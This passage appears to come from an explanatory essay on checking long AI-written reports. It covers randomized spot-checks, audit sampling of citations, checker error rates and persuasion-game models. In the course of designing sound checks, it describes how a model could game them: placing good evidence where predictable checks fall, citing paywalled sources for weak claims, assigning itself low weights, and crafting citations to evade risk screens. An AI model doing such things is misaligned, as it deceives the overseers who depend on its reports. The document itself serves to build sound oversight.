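2. The prover shows that, given these answers, the computation asks exactly these questions and reaches the claimed result. It uses a protocol by Joe Kilian from 1992, which builds on probabilistically checkable proofs.
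3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and she puts each question to the oracle to see whether the answer is right.

The verifier thus uses the encoding to check the formal part of the computation and spot-checks the judgments. If ε is 10 percent, she asks 20 questions, no matter how many the computation includes. If more than 10 percent of the listed answers are false, she misses all the false ones about 12 percent of the time, and repeating the protocol reduces that risk.

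A prover with unlimited computing power could find a second list with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues have another protocol that is safe against such a prover, but its number of questions also grows with the number of rounds in which questions depend on earlier answers.

Their separate result for structured oracles applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. It doesn't need a robust task, and the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks for both polynomials' values there, and asks the oracle the resulting question. One random point is enough because, as in sum-check, a single false answer makes the second polynomial wrong almost everywhere.

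Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle could be a database such as the web, because any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But the verifier then asks about a point between the entries, like the impossible contract with x = 5, and calculating the value there generally means going through the whole database.

### Whether repetition makes an argument robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through repetition, for instance by phrasing a question in several ways or asking several people, then taking the majority answer.

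Majority voting helps with a single question but not with a long chain. If 101 people answer one question, a cheat has to falsify 51 answers to reverse the majority. Suppose instead that three people judge each of the 200 steps in the opening example, and every step needs a majority. Two false answers about the same step, out of 600 in total, are enough to break the chain. The share of answers a cheat has to falsify has fallen from 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. Majority votes protect against raters' occasional slips, but a dishonest prover can choose which answers to falsify.

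Independent lines of evidence help more, provided that each line is short. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of its lines of evidence are sound, and each line is a chain of L steps. If the prover presents every line as sound and the conclusion is false, at least half the lines contain an error, so at least one step in 2L is wrong. For the parish counts, L is 1 and five checks are enough. If L is 5, ε is 10 percent and she needs 29 checks, no matter how many lines there are. She can also pick five lines at random and check every step in them, which takes 25 checks if L is 5 and 1,000 if L is 200.

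Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocol. They also assume that the verifier has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. For many tasks people give AI models, nobody could write such a description.

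## Audit sampling applied to the evidence in an AI report

A verifier often can't tell how many steps in a long AI report could be wrong without overturning its conclusion. It is simpler to ask how many of the report's citations are bad. Financial auditors ask the same about invoices and payments that are too numerous to examine one by one, and they have detailed rules for answering from a sample.

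### How auditors use samples

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as checking only some of the items in an account or class of transactions to judge the whole.

The auditor first decides how much error is acceptable. For sums of money, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, which is the most an account can be wrong without making the company's financial statements materially wrong, even when combined with other errors. For checks on procedures, such as whether a manager approved each payment, the auditor sets a tolerable rate of failures.

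A sample can mislead an auditor into accepting an account that contains too much error (incorrect acceptance) or rejecting one that is fine (incorrect rejection). The risk of incorrect acceptance corresponds to soundness error, and incorrect rejection is a failure of completeness. Auditors worry more about incorrect acceptance because a wrongly rejected account normally gets further checks, which correct the mistake.

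If a single item could be wrong by more than the tolerable misstatement, the auditor examines it in full instead of sampling it. She may group the remaining items by a shared characteristic, such as value, and sample each group separately, which can reduce the number of items she needs to examine.

Next she projects the errors in the sample onto the whole account. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. Since she checked one item in twenty, she projects an overstatement of $60,000, and adds any errors from the items she examined in full. The projection has to be well below the tolerable misstatement. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, she can be reasonably confident in the account with a projection of $10,000 but not with one of $45,000, because the true figure could be above $50,000 if the sample happened to contain slightly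 too little error.

A larger sample reduces these risks, but not what auditors call nonsampling risk. An auditor may use a procedure that can't reveal the error, or read a false document without noticing that it's false. Either could happen even if she examined every item.

### Setting up the audit of a report

Suppose a city council asks an AI model for a report on flood defenses, and the report contains 300 cited claims. At ten minutes each, the pace of Hirsch and colleagues' graduate students, checking them all would take 50 hours. An analyst at the council decides to check a sample. Before she opens any sources, she settles four things:

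- **Item.** An item is one claim together with all the sources cited for it. A sentence that makes two claims counts as two items.
- **Error.** An item is bad if the cited passages, read in context, don't support the claim. She also has to decide how to treat partial support. In Jeong's audit, 47 percent of real citations fell into that category, so this decision can matter more than the size of the sample.
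- **Tolerable rate.** She wants fewer than 5 percent of the items to be bad. With 300 items, she can tolerate 14 bad ones but not 15.
- **Confidence.** She wants 95 percent confidence, meaning that if 15 or more items are bad, she has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting the report.

The analyst will probably be unable to open some of the sources. When auditors are testing procedures, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily count any item they can't check as a failure. The analyst should do the same, because if she replaced each inaccessible source with another item, a model could pass by citing paywalled articles for its weakest claims.

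She then numbers the claims and lets a computer pick the sample at random, after the model has delivered its final text. If the sample passes, she has certified that fewer than 5 percent of the report's citations are bad, but not that its conclusion about flood defenses is correct.

### How many citations to check

The arithmetic is the same as for spot-checking an argument. If a reader checks 59 random citations from a very large set and all are good, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the set are bad. The PCAOB gives almost the same example, with a tolerable failure rate of 5 percent. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low, and one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk is too high.

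The number of items she needs to check depends little on the size of the whole set. She needs 54 clean items for a report with 300 citations and 59 for a report with 30,000. The smaller report needs slightly fewer because each good citation she removes from a small pool has a larger effect on the share of bad ones left.

The general tool is an upper bound on the error rate. It is the highest rate at which a result as good as hers would still occur at least 5 percent of the time. For n clean items from a large set, the bound is

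1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 4.95 percent for 59 items and 22 percent for 12. Even if every item in a small sample passes, the true error rate could be high. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical notes, an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12 errors that AI reviewers had reported. The 95 percent interval for the share of reported errors that were real still had a lower limit of 75.8 percent.

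When the sample contains errors, there is no such simple formula, and auditors look up the bound in a table. One from the American Institute of CPAs, reprinted as McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, gives an upper limit of 5.0 percent for two errors in 125 items. The next table shows how many items the analyst has to check if she is willing to pass a sample with some errors. The last column assumes that only three of the report's 300 citations are bad, so she ought to accept the report.

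| Errors allowed in the sample | Items to check, large set | Items to check, 300 citations | Chance of wrongly rejecting the good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 54 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 83 | 19% |
| 2 | 124 | 108 | 5% |
| 3 | 153 | 131 | 0% |

Rejecting a report for any error in the sample catches bad reports with the fewest checks, but it also rejects this good one almost half the time. If she makes 108 checks and allows up to two errors, she would rarely reject it, but the checking takes 18 hours instead of nine.

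The auditor has to choose a row of the table before she starts. Suppose she plans to check 54 items, finds one error, and then decides to check 29 more and accept the report if those are clean. A bad report can now pass with no errors in the first 54 items, or with one error there and none in the next 29, so her procedure isn't equivalent to the second row. If 15 citations are bad, her chance of accepting the report rises from 5 percent to 7.4 percent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, allow an auditor to decide when to stop during the audit, but only under a rule she fixed in advance and whose chance of error she has calculated.

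They also prove that no procedure can use far fewer checks than simple random sampling. Their theorem is about relevant documents that a search has missed, but the same mathematics applies to bad citations. Suppose an audit always passes a report with no bad citations, and passes one with 15 or more at most 5 percent of the time. When the report is clean, the audit must check at least 19 of the 300 citations on average, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results. Simple random sampling checks 54, less than three times as many.

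Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, applied exact bounds of this kind to real model outputs. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice on two models. Every prompt contained a small table with a missing entry that could change the answer, and the model could look up the entry with one tool call. An answer counted as unsupported if the model committed to it without looking up the entry. Google's Gemma 4 looked up the entry all 512 times, which gives an upper bound of 0.58 percent on its rate of unsupported answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave 33 unsupported answers, or 6.4 percent, with lower and upper bounds of 4.75 and 8.52 percent.

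The calculation treats the 512 responses as independent, although each prompt appeared twice. If the two responses to a prompt always agreed, there would be only 256 independent observations, and Gemma's upper bound would double to about 1.2 percent. Qwen's results suggest that this problem was small, since 29 of the 31 prompts it failed on produced only one failure in two attempts. More importantly, the bounds apply only to these artificial tasks and particular setups, so they don't measure how often the models make unsupported claims in ordinary use.

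### When the checker misses errors

These numbers hold only if the analyst recognizes every bad citation she checks. If she notices only 70 percent of them, and 5 percent of the citations are bad, each item she checks has a 3.5 percent chance of revealing a problem, and she needs 85 clean items from a large set instead of 59.

The 70 percent figure has to hold for every kind of bad citation that matters. If she catches every invented source but never notices an overstated result, she could check all 300 citations and still pass a report full of overstatements.

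Real checkers may do much worse than 70 percent. *One note in three* cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of them. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But vendors have an interest in such results, and automated reviewers also report errors that aren't there.

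Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured both kinds of mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against European treatment guidelines. The team reviewed all 606 of the checker's objections by hand, and a physician confirmed the real errors. Only about half of the objections were to claims that contradicted the guidelines. A single run of the checker caught only 36 to 41 percent of the confirmed errors. That figure is probably too high, because the team looked for errors only on questions where at least one run had raised an objection. With a checker that catches 40 percent of errors, the analyst would need 149 clean items.

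Running the check three times and counting an error as caught if any run flagged it raised the share caught to between 71 and 80 percent. The extra runs take little compute for an automated checker, but each one also adds false alarms.

If the analyst knows how often her checker makes each kind of mistake, she can correct the estimated error rate. Let m be the share of citations that it flags, r the share of bad citations that it catches, and f the share of good ones that it flags by mistake. Then the estimated rate of bad citations is

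(m − f) / (r − f).

If a checker flags 10 percent of the sampled citations, catches 70 percent of bad ones and wrongly flags 4 percent of good ones, the estimated share of bad citations is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04), or about 9 percent. To measure her catch rate and false-flag rate, she needs a set of citations already known to be good or bad, and they have to resemble the citations in the report.

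Without such a correction, a model's published error rate partly reflects the checker's own errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares several automated checkers on this point. It proposes using human judgments to set the threshold at which a checker flags a citation, aiming to guarantee that the checker catches at least a chosen share of unsupported citations. A person can then review the flagged citations.

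Auditors also reduce their samples when they have other evidence. The PCAOB expresses the overall risk as the product of four risks: that an error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other tests miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5 percent and assumes that errors will arise. If the controls miss half of them and her other tests miss 30 percent of those, she can accept a 33 percent risk that the sample misses the remaining errors. At a tolerable error rate of 5 percent, she then needs a sample of only 22 items, all free of errors.

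The council's analyst could count an automated citation checker as a control of this kind. But multiplying the risks is safe only if each check's figure is the chance that it misses an error the earlier checks missed, and two AI checkers may well miss the same errors. Since she doesn't trust the model that wrote the report, she should set the first risk at 100 percent, however good the model's record is.

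### What a pass is worth in a longer report

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far a reader should trust a document after it has passed a partial check. In their model, a document has n claims and a verifier checks b of them at random. The document passes if all b are good. A reliable document has no bad claims, so it always passes, and an unreliable one has f. Let q be the chance that the verifier misses all f bad claims, and p the share of documents that are reliable to begin with. Among documents that pass, the share that are reliable is

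p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Bańka and Chudziak call the probability that a document is reliable, given that it passed, the predictive value of a pass. Suppose half of all documents are reliable, the unreliable ones have two bad claims each, and the verifier checks five claims at random. With 10 claims per document, unreliable documents pass 22 percent of the time, and a document that passes has an 82 percent chance of being reliable. With 80 claims, unreliable documents pass 88 percent of the time, and that chance falls to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent for a document that hasn't been checked. The share of all documents that pass rises from 61 to 94 percent, so an organization that watched only its pass rate would think that quality had improved.

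The formula also gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of trust. For a document that passes to have at least an 80 percent probability of being good, the verifier has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90 percent, it has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. The right level depends on the stakes. If relying on a bad document does four times as much harm as relying on a good one does good, a reader should accept a document only when the probability that it is good is at least 80 percent.

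For a report with 300 claims and two bad ones, 80 percent takes 150 checks. The council's analyst needed only 54 because she was applying a different standard. She accepts up to 14 bad citations, so she wants a report with two to pass, while Bańka and Chudziak count it as unreliable. Finding one of two bad claims among 300 takes far more checks than finding one of 15.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents assembled from the labeled claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS, a related dataset that also uses tables as evidence. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each type and audited each one 20 times. The results matched the formula almost exactly, which was nearly guaranteed because the dataset's labels served as a perfect checker and the computer picked the claims at random. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but, as they acknowledge, provides no evidence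 about real reports or human checkers. Mistakes by the checker lower the value of a pass. In the example with 10 claims, it falls from 82 to 71 percent if the verifier notices 70 percent of the bad claims she checks.

### Sampling in proportion to importance

The plan so far treats a claim about the cost of a flood barrier the same as a claim about the year the council was founded. For items of unequal value, auditors can use monetary unit sampling, a main topic of AICPA & CIMA's *audit sampling audit guide*. The auditor draws individual dollars at random, rather than invoices, and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for $1,000.

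Claims have no dollar amounts, but the analyst can weight them with points. Suppose 20 claims carry the report's main conclusions, 80 support those claims and 200 are background. She checks all 20 main claims, as an auditor would check the largest invoices. She gives each supporting claim five points and each background claim one, for a total of 600, and draws 40 points at random with replacement. Each supporting claim then has a 28 percent chance of being checked, and each background claim has a 6 percent chance.

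If everything passes, she can be 95 percent confident that bad citations account for no more than 43 of the 600 points. At that limit, the bad citations could be for eight supporting claims and three background ones, or for 43 background claims. She has made at most 60 checks, about the same as before, and has a tighter limit on errors that matter but a looser one on trivial errors.

This works only if each claim's points reflect how much the conclusion would change if that claim were wrong. The analyst should therefore assign the points herself, before the draw, because a model assigning them could give its weakest claims one point each.

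### Random and targeted checks

An experienced checker picks the citations that look suspicious, such as those for a surprising statistic, an unfamiliar source, or a claim that a second model has flagged. She will usually find more errors this way than by picking at random. But if she finds errors in 10 of 30 suspicious citations, she can't conclude that a third of the report is bad, nor can she assume the rest is fine if she finds none.

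Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no analysis of such results can make up for the missing checks. Suppose she checks only the 30 suspicious citations, and a second report has the same 30 but only bad citations among its other 270. Her checks would give the same results for both reports, so any limit she calculates from them has to allow for the second one. To say anything about the other 270 without further assumptions, she has to check some of them.

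She can combine the two approaches by checking suspicious citations more often and then correcting for it. Say a program flags 30 of the 300 citations as risky. She checks half of the flagged ones and a tenth of the others, choosing at random within each group:

| Group | Citations | Checked | Bad ones found | Each stands for | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
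| Not flagged | 270 | 27 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 42 | 7 | | 22 |

She found errors in 17 percent of the citations she checked, but the estimate for the whole report is 22 out of 300, or about 7 percent. This estimate is less precise because each bad citation found in the second group counts for ten, so finding one more or one fewer would change it a lot. By a standard measure of this effect, her 42 checks give about as much precision as 33 random ones.

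Masimov and colleagues used such a weighting to estimate how many wrong claims their checker had accepted. A second model reviewed 300 of the accepted claims and disputed 11. A physician who didn't know either model's decision then judged all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89. Pooling these results would give an error rate of 5 percent, but the weighted estimate is 3.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling overstates the rate about threefold, but by their own figures the ratio is about 1.6. The weighted estimate implies about 452 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with an interval from 95 to 963.

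Pinterest does this every day on a far larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Posts are more likely to be sampled if they have more views or a higher risk score from another model. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Pinterest then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it. Every post must have some chance of selection, however harmless it looks, or its violations could never show up in the estimate.

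How much can a rough first screening help? Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit. A verifier looks quickly at K records and checks B of them carefully. A share p of the records are worth checking, and the quick look supplies J bits of information about whether a given record is one of them. However she chooses, the share of her careful checks that hit such a record is on average at most about

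p + 0.59 √(JK/B).

In the council's report, K is 300, and the records worth checking are the bad citations. Suppose 5 percent are bad and the analyst has time for 30 careful checks. Identifying all the bad citations without error would take 0.286 bits per citation. Screening that supplies only 0.005 bits per citation, less than a fiftieth of that, could raise her hit rate from 5 percent to as much as 18 percent. At 18 percent, she would find about five bad citations on average instead of one or two.

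This is an upper limit, and a real screening may fall well short of it. Lei You shows that simply checking the records with the highest scores achieves the same square-root growth when the screening is weak and the share of records checked stays fixed. If careful checks become very scarce, the benefit of screening more records depends on how the scores are distributed. Screening a much larger pool hardly improves the best candidates when scores follow a bell curve, but it helps much more when a few records get extremely high scores.

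The analysis also assumes that nobody tries to fool the screening. You warns that adversaries can write records with the superficial features of true ones. In a report, those features might be a plausible title, a respected journal and a modestly worded claim. Such citations would get low risk scores, and a verifier who checked only high scores would never open them. A random sample is as likely to include them as any other citation.

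### What a clean sample can miss

A verifier can estimate a report's error rate correctly and still miss an error in a claim that a recommendation depends on. Suppose the report recommends a barrier two meters high because of one projection of sea level. A random sample of 54 citations has an 18 percent chance of including that projection. If the sample doesn't include it, she could certify that fewer than 5 percent of the citations are bad even though the one supporting the recommendation is bad. She has to read the argument to find the claims that its recommendations depend on, and check all of them.

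Errors also tend to come in groups. If the model misreads the units in a source, every claim that relies on that source may be wrong. A random sample of individual claims is still valid, but a sample of whole sources can provide much less evidence than the number of claims checked suggests. Suppose the 300 claims come from 30 sources, ten from each. To save time, the analyst picks six sources at random and checks all ten claims from each. She finds 60 good citations, which is more than the 54 she needed. But if the model gets each source either entirely right or entirely wrong, she has made only six observations. At 95 percent confidence, up to ten of the 30 sources, or 100 of the 300 claims, could still be bad.

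A low overall error rate can hide a bad chapter. Fourteen bad citations are fewer than 5 percent of 300, but if they are all in a chapter with 20 citations, most of that chapter's citations are bad. Sampling each chapter separately would probably reveal this, although setting a firm upper limit on every chapter's error rate takes many more checks.

When the analyst finds an error, she should consider its cause as well as count it. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, and notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry. A wrong page number and an invented quotation each count as one error in the table, but the invented quotation suggests that the model may not have read the source at all. The analyst should then check everything else the model attributed to that source, even if the sample as a whole passes.

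The calculations also depend on the prover not knowing which items she will check. If she always checks the first five citations on each page, the model can put its best evidence there, and training could lead it to do so without anyone intending it. The PCAOB lets auditors select items haphazardly, that is, without a rule. That may be good enough for paper files, but people who try to pick at random have habits, such as skipping long documents, that a model could learn. A computer's random draw, made after the report is final, has no such pattern.

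Sampling a report's citations can't reveal evidence that the report doesn't cite. Auditors have the same problem with debts that a company hasn't recorded. The PCAOB explains that sampling recorded items can't detect omitted ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded debts, she can examine payments made after the accounts closed, since a payment in January may settle a bill that belonged in December. To look for unrecorded sales, she can start from shipping documents.

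For an AI report, one such source is the list of documents that the model retrieved but didn't cite. Suppose it found 1,000 documents on flood barriers and cited 100, all of them relevant. The analyst draws 59 of the other 900 at random and finds nothing relevant. At 95 percent confidence, as many as 43 relevant documents could still be among the 900, so the report may have used only 70 percent of the relevant evidence the model found. One of the 43 could contradict the report's conclusion. If the model never searched for contrary studies, they won't be among the 900, so the analyst also has to run her own search.

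## When the speaker knows that only one fact can be checked

The council's analyst had time to check 54 citations, but a verifier may have time for only one check, and the person trying to persuade her may know it. Suppose a job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs. An employer wants to hire him only if his average performance across the two was good enough, but she has time to call just one of his former bosses. He wants the job either way. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out how she can make as few wrong decisions as possible.

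In this model, the prover is called the speaker and the verifier the listener. Several facts together determine whether the listener should accept the speaker's request. The speaker knows all of these facts and wants her to accept whatever they are. The listener knows only how likely each combination of facts is, and she can check one of them.

A rule of persuasion specifies what the speaker may say, which fact the listener then checks (possibly at random), and which results lead her to accept his request. The speaker knows the rule and says whatever is most likely to make her accept. She makes a mistake if she accepts a request she ought to reject or rejects one she ought to accept. The rule's mistake probability is the chance of such a mistake, averaged over all combinations of facts and weighted by how likely each combination is. It counts failures of soundness and completeness together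 and, unlike a soundness error, depends on how common each case is.

### Asking for one strong fact

Let the applicant's performance in each job be a score between 0 and 1, with all pairs of scores equally likely. The employer should hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, the best she can do is call one boss and hire him if his score in that job is at least ½. She then makes a mistake a quarter of the time.

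She does better if she lets him choose the job but demands a score of at least ⅔. This lowers her probability of a mistake to 1/6, and she still makes only one call.

A threshold of ⅔ minimizes her chance of a mistake. Suppose she demands a score of at least z, where z is ½ or more. She wrongly hires applicants who have one score above z but whose total is below 1, which happens with probability (1 − z)². She wrongly rejects applicants whose scores are both below z but add up to at least 1, which happens with probability (2z − 1)²/2. These probabilities add up to ¼ when z is ½, and to 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 when z is ⅔. Even at ⅔, she hires an applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.05, who totals 0.95, and rejects one with 0.6 in both, who totals 1.2.

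### Mistakes that no rule removes

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the chance of a mistake below 1/6. Their main tool, the L-principle, is easiest to see if each job went either well or badly and the employer should hire only applicants who did well in both. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. Under any rule, the employer's chances of a mistake with these three add up to at least 1.

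For the proof, take whatever the applicant with two good jobs would say. After hearing it, the employer does one of these things:

- With probability a, she hires him without a call.
- With probability b, she calls the first boss and hires him because the report is good.
- With probability c, she calls the second boss and hires him because the report is good.
- Otherwise, she rejects him, which is a mistake. This has probability 1 − a − b − c.

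The applicant who did well only in the first job can say the same thing, and he then gets the job with probability a + b or more. The one who did well only in the second job can get it with probability a + c or more. Both of these would be mistakes, so the three chances add up to at least

(1 − a − b − c) + (a + b) + (a + c) = 1 + a,

which is at least 1.

The same proof works whenever a case the listener should accept shares its first fact with one case she should reject and its second fact with another. On a grid, the three cases form an L.

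The same argument applies to scores between 0 and 1. The cases in which both scores are at most ⅔ but add up to at least 1 form a triangle with an area of 1/18. Lowering either score by ⅓ gives a case that the employer should reject, except when the new scores add up to exactly 1, which has probability zero. Each case forms an L with its two lowered versions, so mistakes in this triangle and its two lowered copies have a total probability of at least 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more sets of three triangles that don't overlap with these or each other, which raises the minimum to 3/18, or 1/6.

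The employer would never make a mistake if she could make two calls. With only one call, she will make some mistakes under any rule, but requiring a score of ⅔ leads to a third fewer than ignoring the applicant does.

With two facts, the listener always has a rule that keeps her probability of making a mistake to ⅓ or less. Let p be the probability that she should accept. If she rejects everyone, her mistake probability is p. Alternatively, she can ask the speaker to state both facts, toss a coin to decide which one to check, and accept if he stated that one correctly. An honest speaker with a good case always passes. A speaker with a bad case has to lie about at least one fact, so he passes at most half the time, and her mistake probability is at most (1 − p)/2. The smaller of p and (1 − p)/2 is never more than ⅓. No rule does better than ⅓ when each fact has three equally likely values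 and she should accept only if the two are equal.

### When random choice helps

Suppose a request is justified if at least two of three facts are true, and each fact is true half the time, independently of the others. The speaker names two facts he says are true. The listener checks one of these at random and accepts the request if it is true. A speaker with two or three true facts always passes. A speaker with only one must also name a false one, so he passes half the time. Exactly one fact is true in three of the eight combinations, so the listener makes a mistake with probability 3/16.

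The best rule without random choice has a mistake probability of ¼. For example, the listener could accept if the speaker can show that the first or the second fact is true. With random choice, the lowest possible mistake probability is 3/16, by the L-principle. Each combination with two true facts forms an L with two of the combinations that have only one. Adding the three resulting inequalities counts each one-fact combination twice, so the mistake probabilities across the eight combinations total at least 1½, which averages to 3/16.

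Checking a fact at random helps because the speaker has to state more facts than the listener will check, without knowing which one the listener will pick. This is most useful when one fact reveals nothing by itself. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Each witness gave one of ten times, all equally likely. If the lawyer has to state both times and the judge picks a witness at random, the judge has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake, compared with 9 percent under the best fixed rule.

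A fixed demand is sometimes just as good. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this for two facts spread evenly between 0 and 1, under two conditions. A higher value of either fact must never count against the speaker. And if the listener should reject in two cases, she should also reject in every case between them. The employer's problem meets both conditions. The example with three facts shows that with more than two facts, a fixed demand may not be optimal even when favorable facts add up.

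Rules with the same mistake probability can still treat speakers differently. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two facts has a value from 1 to 5, and the listener should accept if the sum is 6, 8 or 10. Checking a fact at random and demanding to see a 5 both lead to 8 mistakes in 25 on average. Random checking produces only wrongful acceptances, while demanding a 5 produces four wrongful acceptances and four wrongful rejections. The results still hold if the listener gives more weight to the kind of mistake they consider worse.

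### When the speaker chooses the evidence

An AI model that quotes a source chooses which passage to quote. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) study a speaker who also chooses what evidence to show but can't fake it. The listener's rule specifies only which evidence persuades her.

Suppose the speaker claims that most of a five-member committee supports a plan. Each member is as likely to support it as not, and he can show letters from at most two supporters. If any two letters persuade the listener, she is wrong whenever exactly two members support the plan, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations.

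She can do better by dividing the committee beforehand into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only two letters from the same group. Any three supporters include two from the same group, so the speaker can always persuade her when he is right. When there are only two supporters, he can persuade her only if they belong to the same group, which happens in 4 of the 32 combinations. No rule does better. It doesn't matter which members she puts in each group, because the division helps only by leaving him fewer pairs to choose from.

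In this version the listener never gains by responding at random. Suppose some evidence persuades her only part of the time. If at least half of the speakers who would rely on it have a good case, she can accept it more often without making more mistakes. If not, she can stop accepting it. Repeating this eventually removes all the randomness.

Finding the best rule can be hard when there are many facts and kinds of evidence. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) proves that even finding a rule whose result is within a factor slightly below 2 of the best is computationally hard in general.

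### How people play these games

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested both models with 540 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, the speaker saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told the listener what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. The listener earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the speaker earned a point whenever the listener accepted. Before deciding, the listener saw no cards, one card of her own choice, or one card of the speaker's choice.

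| What the listener saw | Right decisions, 11 or more | Best equilibrium | Right decisions, 9 or more | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 52% | 56% | 64% | 66% |
| One card, her choice | 78% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| One card, the speaker's choice | 77% | 81% | 83% | 89% |

The "best equilibrium" columns give the highest share of right decisions that she could expect if both players responded optimally to each other. Seeing one card helped a great deal. As the theory predicts for this equilibrium, it made no significant difference who chose the card, although the players behaved quite differently in the two games.

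In the sessions with a threshold of 11, speakers who claimed a good hand and had two different cards showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. When listeners chose which card to check, they picked the card claimed to be higher only 65 percent of the time. They seemed more concerned with catching lies than with finding strong evidence, and they usually accepted if the card matched the claim, even when it was low. As a result, they accepted 44 percent of the bad hands that contained a 7 or higher, compared with 68 percent when the speaker chose the card, but they accepted more of the other bad hands, 23 percent compared with 14 percent.

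Listeners who chose which card to check could have done better with one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always checked the card the speaker said was higher, and accepted only when the speaker claimed a good hand and the card was both as stated and at least 7. Checking a card at random and accepting whenever it matched the claim would have been right 79 percent of the time. The 85 percent is higher than the theory predicts because about a fifth of speakers with bad hands told the truth.

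### When silence counts against the speaker

If a speaker can prove everything he knows, a skeptical listener may not need to ask for anything. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each made this argument in 1981. Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, on a scale from 1 to 10, and can either prove it or stay silent. If the quality is 10, he proves it. Buyers then assume that silence means 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 also does better by proving it. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn, until buyers take silence to mean the lowest quality.

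This reasoning fails if the seller may have no proof, because he might be silent for that reason alone. It can also fail if proof is expensive. And it doesn't apply to the job applicant, who can prove only one score and has to leave the other unproved, however high it is. The employer can still infer from his choice that the other score is probably lower.

*The Limits of Verifiability* considers a speaker who knows more than his evidence can prove. Tying his claims to the evidence makes them more credible, but it also stops him from explaining where the evidence is misleading. This helps the speaker and listener communicate when their interests conflict enough, but hinders communication when their interests are close.

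Listeners also have to be skeptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that speakers in a laboratory game disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many listeners trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

### What the model assumes

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that a check is always accurate. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) replaces the accurate check with an imperfect signal, such as a worker's sales record. If only one ability matters and a better record always points to a better worker, the firm gains nothing by asking workers about themselves, since good and bad workers would say the same thing. If both technical and social skills matter, the firm can gain by letting each worker choose which skill it will judge him on.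 A technically strong worker can then distinguish himself by his technical results.

The model also assumes that the listener can commit to her rule, but she would sometimes follow it without commitment. Suppose every applicant names his higher score, t. The other score is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t, so the two add up to at least 1 with probability (2t − 1)/t. This is more than ½ exactly when t is more than ⅔, so the employer would want to follow her rule even if she weren't bound by it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove a similar result for every optimal rule in the 2006 model with finitely many cases, but it depends on the speaker behaving in a particular way, and other equilibria can be worse for the listener. The result can also fail when she has three options instead of two. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traces the result to a condition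 on how her preferences relate to the speaker's.

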